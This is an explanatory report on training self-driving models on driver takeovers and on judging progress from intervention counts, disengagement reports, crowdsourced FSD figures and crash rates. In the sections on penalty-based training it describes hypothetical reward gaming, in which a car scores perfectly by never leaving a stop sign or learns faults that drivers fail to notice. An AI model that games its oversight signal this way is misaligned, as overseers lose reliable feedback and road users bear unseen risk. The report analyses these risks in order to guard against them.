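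## Training the driving model on takeovers

After sorting the takeovers and deciding how much weight to give driving without them, a developer still has to train the model on the recordings. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this stage *post-training*. It starts with a model that can already drive and aims to improve how the model drives when it is in control, rather than how closely it matches recordings.

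Take the car that drives at 36 km/h towards a parked van until the driver brakes hard, 13 metres away. A developer can train on that clip in at least six ways:

| Use of the clip | Taken as correct | Taken as wrong | Assumption about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correction | The driver's braking | Nothing | Drives well and acts in time |
| Give parts of the clip different weights | The braking and the ordinary driving | The seconds before the takeover | Drives well and takes over soon after the error |
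| Penalise the takeover | Nothing in particular | Whatever led to the takeover | Takes over more often when the car drives badly |
| Prefer the driver's action | The braking, compared with the model's plan | The model's plan at that moment | Acts better than the model would have |
| Attach a warning in words | A sentence such as "slow down for the van" | The model's own description | Took over for a known reason |
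| Rebuild the scene for practice | Whatever scores well in the simulator | Crashes and other failures there | Takes over in scenes worth practising |

### Copying the correction

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, lets the model drive and then asks an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, call this unnatural for time-sensitive tasks such as driving. It is hard for an expert who isn't holding the wheel to say, frame by frame, how far they would have turned it. In HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues (2019), the expert instead watches the model drive, takes control when it drives badly, and then hands control back. The developer adds the frames the expert drove to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats the process with the new version.

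In theory, training on takeovers limits compounding error. Under plain imitation, the harm from small errors can grow with the square of a drive's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the harm. DAgger and related methods reduce this to growth in proportion to length, but that guarantee requires an expert who drives almost as well as possible.

Luo and colleagues tested HG-DAgger with worse experts, using programs as the experts. When a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen, the model scored 73 out of 100 with an expert whose own level was about 90. It scored 60 with an expert at about 40, and 29 with one at about 10. A model that copies corrections tends to inherit the weaknesses of whoever makes them. With the van, it inherits the late braking. Copying real takeovers can still help on balance, as it did in Ren and colleagues' rebuilt scenes.

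### Giving parts of the clip different weights

A developer can keep imitation but change how much each frame counts. If $\ell_i$ is the model's error on frame $i$, training makes the following sum small:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

Ren and colleagues cite Sirius, a robot-training method by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, as an example of using human interventions to reweight imitation data.

Suppose a one-minute clip has 600 frames, of which 60 come from the six seconds before the takeover and 30 show the driver's correction. With equal weights, the correction makes up 5% of the clip. If the developer gives the suspect frames before the takeover a weight of 0 and the correction frames a weight of 10, the correction makes up 37% of the total weight. The model no longer learns to hold its speed towards the van, but it doesn't learn to brake earlier, because no frame shows that. Large weights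 also multiply the harm from needless takeovers, since frames of a driver pulling in for coffee would also count ten times as much.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to know what the car should have done, only how to score what it did. Kendall and colleagues (2018) scored a car by how far it drove before the safety driver intervened. In RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), Luo and colleagues give the model −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step. They reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so a driver who brakes clumsily for a van still shows that something was wrong.

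The method learns to estimate the total penalty that will follow each action, giving less weight to later penalties. If each step reduces the weight by 1% and the model plans ten times a second, an action two seconds before the takeover receives 82% of the penalty, and an action 20 seconds before receives 13%. So the method needs no fixed pre-takeover window, and it assigns some of the penalty to a wrong lane choice made 20 seconds before the turn.

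To separate the harmful actions in those 20 seconds from the harmless ones, the method also needs data on what happens when the car acts differently. Holding speed four seconds before the van is harmless if the car can still brake gently a second later. The method can learn this only from drives in which the car did brake gently and nobody took over. RLIF gets such drives by putting the partly trained model back under supervision after every round. This is much harder with a car than with a robot arm, and Luo and colleagues leave the safety of such trials to future work.

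They tested how much the timing of interventions matters by comparing two simulated supervisors. One intervened at random. The other nearly always intervened (95% of the time) when it judged its own action to be better than the model's by more than a set tolerance, and intervened in 5% of the other steps. The scores below are averages over experts of three skill levels, and 100 is the score of a strong reference expert:

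| Simulated task | RLIF, judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turns a pen | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopper | 109 | 91 | 49 |

Judged interventions worked better on all three tasks, which supports the idea that the decision to step in carries information. But with random interventions the hopper still reached 91, far above HG-DAgger's score. Random timing contains no information about mistakes, so some of RLIF's advantage on that task must come from something other than when the interventions happen. The results with random interventions also varied a lot between runs.

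A person then supervised a real robot arm. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm had learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. The paper mentions driving only as an example.

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound that treats a supervisor's driving and their judgement separately:

$$V^{*} - V \le \min\{V^{*} - V_{\text{drive}},\; V^{*} - V_{\text{judge}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

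$V^{*}$ is the value of the best possible driving, $V$ is the value of the trained model's driving, and $V_{\text{drive}}$ is the value of the supervisor's own driving. $V_{\text{judge}}$ is the value of the driving the supervisor judges the model against. In the last term, $\delta$ is the supervisor's tolerance, $\epsilon$ measures how often the model departs from what the supervisor would do or has in mind, and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Suppose the best possible value is 100, the supervisor's own driving has a value of 40, and the driving they judge against has a value of 95. Leaving the last term aside, the trained model falls short of the best by at most 5. The matching bound for DAgger depends only on the supervisor's own driving, so it allows a shortfall of up to 60.

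The proof assumes that the supervisor usually intervenes when the car does worse than the benchmark by more than the tolerance, and rarely otherwise. Customers violate this assumption when they take over to park, to speed or because a passenger is nervous.

A penalty for takeovers can also give a perfect score to a car that never moves off from a stop sign. In RLIF, the highest possible score is zero, and the car gets it as long as nobody intervenes. Drivers would intervene, but mostly by pressing the accelerator. If the developer counts only disengagements, this doesn't lower the car's score, so training doesn't discourage waiting. Under the reward that Kendall and colleagues used, a car earns nothing while it waits and can score higher by driving.

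### Preferring the driver's action to the model's

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) defines a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour, and a correction as a change that improves a given piece of behaviour. The driver who brakes 13 metres from the van is making a correction, which shows that braking there is better than carrying on, but not that it is the best way to approach a van.

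*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, trains on such comparisons. For a scene $x$ with a preferred action $y_w$ and a rejected action $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

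Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an action, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move away from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely than it was in the copy, or the rejected action becomes less likely. The developer doesn't have to define a score for good driving to train the model this way.

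*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) applies this idea to an end-to-end driving model in the CARLA simulator. The driver is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that has access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a fixed amount. In each round of training, the model first learns to imitate the takeovers, mixed with its original training data, and then learns to prefer PDM-Lite's action to its own first choice.

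For the second stage they use SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - m\big) + \log \sigma(-m)$$

Both $\beta$ and the margin $m$ are 0.1. If the model gives its own plan a probability of 60% and the program's plan 10%, the loss is 0.098. If training changes these probabilities to 40% and 30%, the loss falls to 0.015. Once the program's plan is the model's first choice, the loss compares that plan with itself and is zero, so the clip no longer changes the model.

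Liu and colleagues tried each stage alone and both together on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for infractions. The success rate is the share of routes it completes on time without a violation. After one round:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
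| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both | 65.85 | 34.88% |

They argue that imitation makes the right action more likely without suppressing the wrong one, and that training on preferences alone can do little while the model can't yet handle the situation. The results in the table fit this, but the gap in success rate between preferences alone and both stages is only about four routes.

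The model improved until the fourth round, when it reached a driving score of 71.39 and completed 40.83% of the routes. The models Liu and colleagues compared it with included DriveAdapter (64.22 and 33.08%), DriveTransformer (63.46 and 35.01%) and VAD, on which they based their own (42.35 and 15.00%). Before any takeover training, their model already had about two thirds of its final lead over VAD in driving score, but only about two fifths of its final lead in the share of routes completed. They describe their result as the best on the benchmark, but SimLingo, also from 2025, has a driving score of 84.79 in a later comparison by Gao and colleagues.

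The trained model also still tended to stay put after stopping, a fault much like the one at the stop sign. Liu and colleagues so added a fixed rule that makes the car accelerate for one second if it has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. In a test before the takeover training, this rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 28.76% to 14.29%, but the car also committed more infractions. None of their takeovers covered hesitation, because their program stepped in only for collisions and steering.

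Preference training on real takeovers carries a risk that didn't arise in this study. If a driver takes over to stop for coffee, imitation teaches the model to pull in at the café. Preference training does too, but it also makes the good plan to drive on less likely. When Ren and colleagues trained their scorer with preference pairs that counted the recorded path as the better one, the resulting driving model did slightly worse than with no preferences. Their experiment tested a scorer rather than DPO itself, but the pairs didn't bring the gain that they brought in CARLA.

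### Adding warnings in words

Gao and colleagues built TakeVLA from SimLingo and also trained it on PDM-Lite's takeovers. The model writes a sentence before it plans a path. For the last second before each takeover, they corrected only the sentence, not the path.

After this, training continues in rebuilt takeover scenes. The model generates eight responses to the same moment, and a simple simulation runs each one forward for two seconds. A response loses points for straying from PDM-Lite's path and 30 points for a collision. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

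In the first round, plain imitation of the takeovers raised the success rate from 64.84% to 68.52%. The reworded sentences, the warnings and the practice together brought it only to 68.81%. They improved safety margins more, raising the average time to collision from 7.56 to 8.16 seconds. After three rounds, the driving score was 89.72 and the success rate was 73.73%.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also had PDM-Lite take over when the car was stuck in dense traffic. In tests without a rule that nudges a stationary car forward, TakeVLA ran out of time on 9.22% of routes, compared with 12.39% for SimLingo. A model can apparently learn to hesitate less if it is trained on takeovers prompted by hesitation.

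### Human drivers in a simulator

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used people instead of a program. Their model first drove through simulated traffic. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene for a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who watched the model drive and took over when the situation became dangerous. The recordings included the camera images, the model's action, the driver's action and where the driver was looking. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the driver's action.

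In one scene, the car ahead changed lanes in the rain and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The model treated the lane change as a sign that the road was clear and braked too late. The human driver was watching the broken-down vehicle, not the car ahead. After training, the model changed lanes in time.

This procedure uses only scenes that had already ended in a failure, which excludes most needless takeovers in advance. Customers' takeovers are not screened this way.

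Fang and colleagues report that training raised the driving score from 53.26 to 72.18 and the success rate from 20% to 50%. They tested on Dev10, a subset of Bench2Drive, but most of the models they compare with were scored on other parts of the benchmark, so the claimed lead of almost 8 points over the next best model is not a like-for-like comparison. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, the model succeeded on five after training, up from two.

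### Keeping the scene and ignoring the correction

A developer who doubts the driver's correction can discard it and keep only the scene. Ren and colleagues describe World Engine (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as a system that searches driving logs for dangerous situations, generates variations of the traffic in them and trains the model on the variations. They say its developers report improvements in road tests. DRARL uses takeovers similarly but also looks for the reason behind each one.

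When takeovers are used only to choose scenes for practice in a simulator, a late or clumsy response by the driver doesn't harm the model. A takeover to stop for coffee just adds an uneventful scene to the practice set. The results then depend on the simulator and on how the developer scores the driving in it. If the score covers only collisions and progress, the model won't learn to stop jerking the wheel before a junction, even though drivers take over for that.

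The logs can also bias the simulator. Some simulators are *world models*, which are generative models that predict how a driving scene will continue. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) questions whether real driving data are representative enough to teach these models every future that a car must account for. Takeover clips are a clear example, because the driver usually intervenes before a crash. A world model trained on thousands of these clips might predict that a car heading for a van will somehow stop in time.

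### Who took over in these studies

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from takeovers by programs:

| Study | Who took over | Where the takeovers happened | Where the trained model was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Programs, and one person for the robot arm | Simulated robots and a real arm | The same tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | A program | CARLA | CARLA |
| Gao and colleagues | A program | CARLA | CARLA |
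| Fang and colleagues | People in virtual reality | Replayed failures | CARLA |
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers | Public roads | Scenes rebuilt from real takeovers |

PDM-Lite follows the same rules every time, so boredom and honking from behind don't affect when it takes over. Its reason for each takeover is also known, so Gao and colleagues could write the right warning automatically. Even so, Liu and colleagues had to inspect its takeovers and discard some in which it collided, left the route or got stuck.

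PDM-Lite's perfect knowledge also has a drawback, because it may brake for something the model's camera can't see, and the model can't learn to react to that. Gao and colleagues suspect that this is why time to collision stopped improving after their first round. Real drivers have much the same view of the road ahead as the car's front camera, so their corrections may be easier to learn from in this respect.

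### Excessive caution

Takeover clips show danger unusually often, so a model trained on them may start to brake unnecessarily. DRARL's car, for instance, avoided every rushing pedestrian in its tests but got stuck in 18% of those tests.

Fang and colleagues say their model is slower and less comfortable than some others because the drivers it learned from were cautious. Their figures only partly support this. The drivers may have been cautious, but training on their takeovers raised the model's efficiency, a measure of its speed relative to other traffic, from 91 to 145, and its comfort score from 19 to 34. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, efficiency hardly changed and comfort rose slightly. However, benchmark averages can hide needless braking at particular places.

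A better test is to pair each dangerous scene with a similar one in which braking is unnecessary. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did this with pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle, using constructed scenes instead of takeovers. Five rounds of training raised the share of tests without a collision from 26% to 58% for one model and from 39% to 77% for another, while unnecessary braking in the paired scenes never exceeded 1.3%. In a trial with a real car, the second model passed safely 4 times out of 5, up from once before training. So a model can learn to avoid a particular danger without braking unnecessarily, at least when the developer checks for this. For the stop sign, the pair would be a junction with a half-hidden cyclist and the same junction without one.

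### Loss of earlier skills

Neural networks can lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover data in training from 10% to 100%. The model drove best at 20%. Beyond that, its driving score and success rate fell as the share grew, and both were lowest when it trained on takeovers alone.

Their sampling numbers suggest why. They drew 500,000 samples in each of eight passes, from about 50,000 takeover frames and 3.1 million original ones. At a 20% share, training uses each takeover frame about 16 times on average and each original frame about once. At 100%, it uses each takeover frame about 80 times and includes no ordinary driving.

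Developers can also limit what training changes. Ren and colleagues retrain only the parts of the model that propose and select paths. Liu and colleagues mix the original data into the imitation stage. In the preference stage, they leave it out and take much smaller training steps instead. After takeover training, their model drove much better, even though its plans on recorded drives were slightly further from the expert's (0.91 metres on average, up from 0.87). A developer who measured only that error would have thought the model had got worse.

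### Overfitting to rare cases

A model may also learn the details of the few takeovers it has seen instead of the general lesson. The post-trained model of Zhong and colleagues still fails in scenes with kinds of object that were absent from its training data, such as a wall. They trace another error in their tests to training data in which construction zones appear mostly on the right side of the road. Real takeovers could produce a similar bias. For example, if most customers who take over near roadworks are on the same motorway, the model may learn the details of that motorway instead of how to handle roadworks in general.

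Liu and colleagues have some evidence against severe overfitting. Takeover training raised the average driving score from 68.17 to 76.67 on a separate set of simulated scenes with hidden dangers, for which they did no extra training. Their main result is a weaker test for overfitting, because they collected the takeovers on training routes with the same kinds of scenario that the model had handled badly. Fang and colleagues show that their model learned to slow down where roadside plants could hide a pedestrian, and later slowed down beside a stopped vehicle that hid one. This is encouraging, but they picked the second scene because it resembled the first.

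### Fewer takeovers without better driving

Training a model to avoid takeovers improves its driving only to the extent that drivers take over because of bad driving. In the earlier example, drivers caught 75 of 100 swerves but only 5 of 100 missed detections, which gave 80 interventions for 200 faults. If training made the car ignore doubtful objects, so that it stopped swerving but missed 100 more objects, there would still be 200 faults, but drivers would catch only 10. A penalty for takeovers would strongly favor this change, although missing an object may be far more dangerous than swerving.

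Luo and colleagues found a related effect in simulation, where the trained model performed worse the less accurately the supervisor judged its actions. With an accurate supervisor, interventions fell as the success rate rose, but that link depends on the supervisor. These experiments don't show how often a car would learn to drive in ways that keep real drivers from noticing its faults.

The risk of favouring unnoticed faults is greatest when training scores only takeovers. Imitation and preference learning train the model towards something a person did, so they can't favour a fault just because nobody noticed it. They don't correct unnoticed faults either, since those produce no clip. Methods that also learn from the absence of a takeover, such as Expert Intervention Learning and MILE, may even reinforce them. A developer who penalises takeovers could add other penalties, for example for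 simulated collisions, and have reviewers check driving without takeovers before and after training.

### What developers say they do

Developers' own accounts are patchy and hard for outsiders to check. Comma.ai described its training in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (April 2025). It builds a simulator from recordings of real driving, lets the model drive there, and trains it to imitate what people did. The paper calls doing this kind of training on real roads "costly and impractical". According to the paper, the model is exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes in the simulator, without a driver having to take over.

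Ren and colleagues (November 2026) give the most detailed account of training on customers' takeovers. The paper's corresponding author is at the Chinese carmaker Changan. The paper presents the method as a practical way to prepare over-the-air updates, but it doesn't establish that customers have received a model trained this way. Changan employees also worked on TakeAD, and Xiaomi's car division worked on TakeVLA, but both used simulated takeovers.

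Tesla's spring 2026 release notes ask drivers to help improve the software by choosing a reason after an intervention. Tesla could train the model on clips of the interventions, use the clips to find scenes for the model to practice on, or count complaints to decide what its engineers should work on next.

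## What intervention counts show about progress

Developers and outsiders also count interventions to judge whether a new version drives better than the last. The usual measure is the distance driven with the software on per intervention. Many interventions have nothing to do with faults, so published figures often count only disengagements that someone considered "critical" or "necessary", and the result depends on who makes that judgement.

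### Who decides what counts

In October 2024, Elon Musk claimed that FSD would "soon exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Tesla releases no data to check this against. Even with the data, the claim would be hard to check without a definition of "critical".

The FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from Tesla owners, publishes its definitions. It counts a disengagement as critical if the driver acted for safety, for example to avoid an accident or to stop the car running a red light, and as non-critical if the driver acted out of courtesy or because of a wrong lane. A light press of the accelerator is not a disengagement, so the driver at the stop sign could press it every day without affecting the headline figure. Owners apply these definitions themselves, and two owners could log the same event differently. For example, if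 a driver brakes early for a red light, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped.

A developer's engineers and managers decide which faults matter. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who had routinely seen FSD speeding in the recordings. According to The Next Web (2026), engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority. If a developer leaves speeding out of its critical count, the count can improve even if the car speeds as often as before.

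### A better figure from the same software

Suppose the software makes one fault every 50 miles in the city and one every 200 miles on the highway, and this never changes. At first, drivers correct 75% of the faults and also intervene 40 times when nothing is wrong. Once they trust the software more, they correct only half of the faults and intervene needlessly 20 times. They may also start using it mostly on the highway. Over 10,000 miles, this gives:

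| | City / highway miles | Faults | Faults corrected | Needless interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6,000 / 4,000 | 140 | 105 | 40 | 69 |
| More trust | 6,000 / 4,000 | 140 | 70 | 20 | 111 |
| Easier roads | 2,000 / 8,000 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 2,000 / 8,000 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 167 |

With both changes, the figure improves 2.4-fold although the software is the same. More trust alone raises it from 69 to 111 miles, while the number of uncorrected faults doubles from 35 to 70.

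A developer can account for the choice of roads by publishing separate figures for city and highway driving. Drivers' trust in the software is harder to account for, because the intervention count is the same whether drivers tolerated a fault or no fault occurred.

The mix of roads has already caused confusion. In early 2025, Musk praised the tracker's figure of 723 highway miles per disengagement for version 13 of FSD. Electrek objected that much of the improvement was a one-time gain, because Tesla had only just begun using on highways the end-to-end networks it already used in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that the city figure was only 40 miles, up from 21.

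A month later, Electrek reported 624 miles for highways and 489 miles overall. If the city figure was still about 40 miles, testers must have driven about 98% of their miles on highways. More likely, the figures don't all count the same events.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered disengagements in which the car detected a failure of its own technology or the driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies had to report their monthly mileage, the type of road, who started the disengagement, and the cause in plain language.

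Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The department warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

The reports excluded both Level 2 systems such as FSD and cars in commercial service under a deployment permit. If a company moved its easiest streets from testing into commercial service, the miles driven there would no longer count, and its reported figure could get worse even as its cars improved.

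During the consultation on new rules, stakeholders argued that companies had to report too many routine disengagements that had nothing to do with safety. The California DMV agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If even the regulator read the rule more broadly than its wording, companies probably interpreted it differently too.

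In 2018, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog called crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, and they take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The change removes many uninformative takeovers from the reports, but it may also remove cases where the software drives badly although nothing has broken. It is unclear, for example, whether a car that waits ten seconds at an empty junction has malfunctioned,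 and the company makes the first judgement.

The new rules also require reports of hard braking during tests. As proposed by the DMV, an event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so nobody has to judge whether the event was critical. But hard braking may be the right response to another driver's mistake, and software can fail without braking hard. For example, Ren and colleagues' deployed model hit a simulated pedestrian while braking at only about 2.5 m/s². The braking count would not include that collision, though a crash report would cover it.

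Inside Global Tech reports that since July 2026, police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations by automated cars. According to the California DMV's adopted text, the new rules still apply only to Levels 3 to 5, so they produce no figures for FSD.

### The crowdsourced Tesla figures

The best public count of interventions for Tesla's FSD comes from owners. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how contributors to the FSD Community Tracker, a site hosted by early FSD tester Elias Martinez, log problems from inside the car as they happen. Musk has cited the tracker but does not share Tesla's own disengagement data.

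The latest figure comes from Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an analysis on a personal blog:

| Date | FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 13 | 489 | Electrek |
| July 2025 | 13.2.9 | About 340 | Hetzner |
| June 2026 | 14 | About 1,950 | Roth |

The figure of 489 miles per critical disengagement came from only about 15,000 miles of driving, which implies about 31 critical disengagements. With so few, the true average could be anywhere from about 340 to 710 miles, so the later fall to 340 doesn't show that Tesla made version 13 worse.

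Tesla had promised that version 13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5, which went 183 miles according to the tracker. Electrek calculated a 2.7-fold improvement. Even 710 miles would be less than a fourfold improvement, so Tesla probably fell short of its promise, at least on the roads these owners drove.

For version 14, the tracker's figure for city miles per critical disengagement first jumped to 9,300 and then fell sharply. Roth attributes this mainly to the small number of early testers. If testers have driven 9,300 miles with one critical disengagement, a second one the next day halves the figure. This explanation is plausible, and the early figure had a very wide uncertainty range.

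Roth also considers whether Tesla's free trial brought in inexperienced drivers or the software got worse, but largely rejects both explanations for critical disengagements, partly because the share of drives without one hardly changed. That share is too insensitive to settle the question. If the average drive is 15 miles, 99.84% of drives have no critical disengagement at a rate of one per 9,300 miles, and 99.23% have none at one per 1,950 miles. The distance falls by almost four fifths, but the share falls by only 0.6 percentage points, and Roth treats differences smaller than that as negligible.

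Comparing the same testers on versions 13 and 14 is more useful. Of 387 testers, 17 had usable figures for both, and 12 of these did at least as well on version 14. But this group includes only people with a critical disengagement on both versions, and they may have driven on different roads with each.

The tracker's contributors are volunteers, mostly experienced and motivated FSD users in North America. The site recognises its top contributors every week, which might encourage long highway trips, and experienced drivers may know which junctions to avoid. Both would raise the distance per disengagement, while contributors who deliberately look for faults would lower it. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and the balance can change between software versions as people join and leave.

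### Reasons to intervene or to wait

Since version 14.3.3, Tesla has shown owners how many miles the car has driven since the last intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver who has gone 300 miles without intervening may tolerate a clumsy turn to keep the streak going. There seem to be no figures on how many drivers do this.

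People who film their drives have a similar incentive if their audience wants to see the car manage alone. Fortune noted in 2024 that some Tesla influencers benefit financially from supporting Musk. Others may attract viewers by filming failures. In July 2025, a man posted about a 42-minute ride in a Tesla robotaxi, which he called "almost perfect". The car had failed to stop for a train at a railway crossing, and the safety monitor had to stop it. In a simple count, that ride has one intervention, the same as a ride on which the monitor corrected a slow start.

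Paid test drivers intervene according to their instructions. Suppose the software gets into difficulty 100 times and would recover by itself within two seconds in 80 of those cases. Drivers told to act immediately would intervene 100 times, but drivers told to wait two seconds would intervene 20 times. The second instruction makes the same software look five times better, so a company can't compare two versions fairly if it changes the instruction between them.

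A developer can also improve its figures by choosing which recordings to review first. If engineers begin with the routes that popular testers film, they will fix faults there sooner than elsewhere. The videos and the counts from those routes will then overstate how much the software has improved for other customers.

### Crash rates

Crash rates don't depend on whether a driver called an intervention critical. Tesla compiled a page of evidence, *Article 39*, for regulatory approval in Europe. In it, Tesla claims that FSD has 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than people driving Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Major collisions are severe ones, such as those that set off an airbag.

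These collision rates measure the software and its driver together. They exclude collisions that the driver prevents, so a rate can be low even if the driver often has to intervene.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off before a difficult left turn, any crash during the turn counts as a manual driving crash. Tesla separates the figures by type of road, but acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was. It describes the results as associations rather than proof that FSD caused the difference.

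Tesla's comparison with the American average requires further assumptions. Tesla estimates the average from government figures for miles driven and for vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. These figures are not split between highways and other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars. It considers the comparison within its own fleet more direct.

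Crashes are also too rare to be a quick way to evaluate a new version. Tesla's customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, and Roth cites a Tesla figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles. At that rate, the whole fleet would have about seven major crashes a week. If every car ran a version for three weeks, Tesla would see about 22 major crashes, and the measured rate could easily be 40% too high or too low by chance.

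Small test fleets can drive too few miles to show that collisions are rare. Tesla reports more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in Europe without a collision caused by FSD's performance. Zero collisions over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one per 265,000 miles. Test drivers may also have prevented some collisions.

### Fixed tests and random clips

A developer can give two versions of its software the same tests, so that differences in roads can't explain the result. Tesla reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each at a particular feature such as a crossing or roundabout. It claims a pass rate above 99%, which still leaves many failures, including about 77 in 6,974 roundabout tests. If a drive has 50 such features and the car has a 99% chance of passing each one, it completes the drive without a failure only about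 60% of the time. Engineers can also tune the software for routes they test repeatedly, and the tests won't reveal faults that occur elsewhere.

Closed-loop tests on held-out takeovers, like those of Ren and colleagues, still include only scenes where a driver took over, so they leave out faults that drivers tolerate.

This choice of scenes can also favour a new version. Suppose two versions each fail in 1% of all scenes, but in different ones. If the test contains only scenes that the old version failed, the old version scores 0% and the new one close to 100%, although they are equally good. This bias would be weaker in Ren and colleagues' test, because the deployed model passed about 71% of the scenes. A developer can reduce the bias further by adding scenes in which nobody took over.

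Audits of random clips don't depend on takeovers, but the developer has to sample from all driving. Tesla describes checking 708 random clips from Europe, but it drew them only from cases in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This result helps show whether FSD keeps pace with traffic, but not how often it speeds. Tesla also compared FSD's speed with that of other drivers rather than with the legal limit.

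Random audits are also an inefficient way to find rare faults. At 30 mph, a one-minute clip covers half a mile. Reviewers would have to watch about 3,900 clips, or 65 hours of driving, to see one fault that is as rare as critical disengagements are in the tracker's latest figure.

### Holding the road, driver and version constant

If the same drivers use the same version on the same roads and intervene less often over time, the software can't be the reason. The drivers may trust it more or pay less attention, traffic may have become lighter, or the drop may be due to chance. Measuring this drop is useful because some of the decline after an update might have happened without the update.

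To measure an update's effect, a developer could send it to half of its drivers, chosen at random, and leave the other half on the old version for a few weeks. Suppose both groups start at 20 interventions per 1,000 miles on their usual commutes, and the rate falls to 12 with the update and to 17 without it. The updated group's rate falls by 40%, but compared with the other group, the update reduces interventions by only 29%.

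This method is also limited because drivers know when they have a new version. They may test it deliberately, or trust it more because the release notes promise improvements. Comparing reports from the same places doesn't solve this problem. The FSD Community Tracker estimates how many problems Tesla has fixed by checking whether owners report the same type of disengagement within 110 metres of an earlier one. A problem can therefore look fixed because owners have started to avoid the place or put up with the fault.

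If the updated group still intervenes less after all these checks, the new version gives those drivers fewer reasons to step in on those roads. It may still make as many mistakes if drivers notice fewer of them. The developer can check by having people review random clips from both groups without telling them which version was driving. If the reviewers also find fewer mistakes in the updated group's clips, the software has probably improved.
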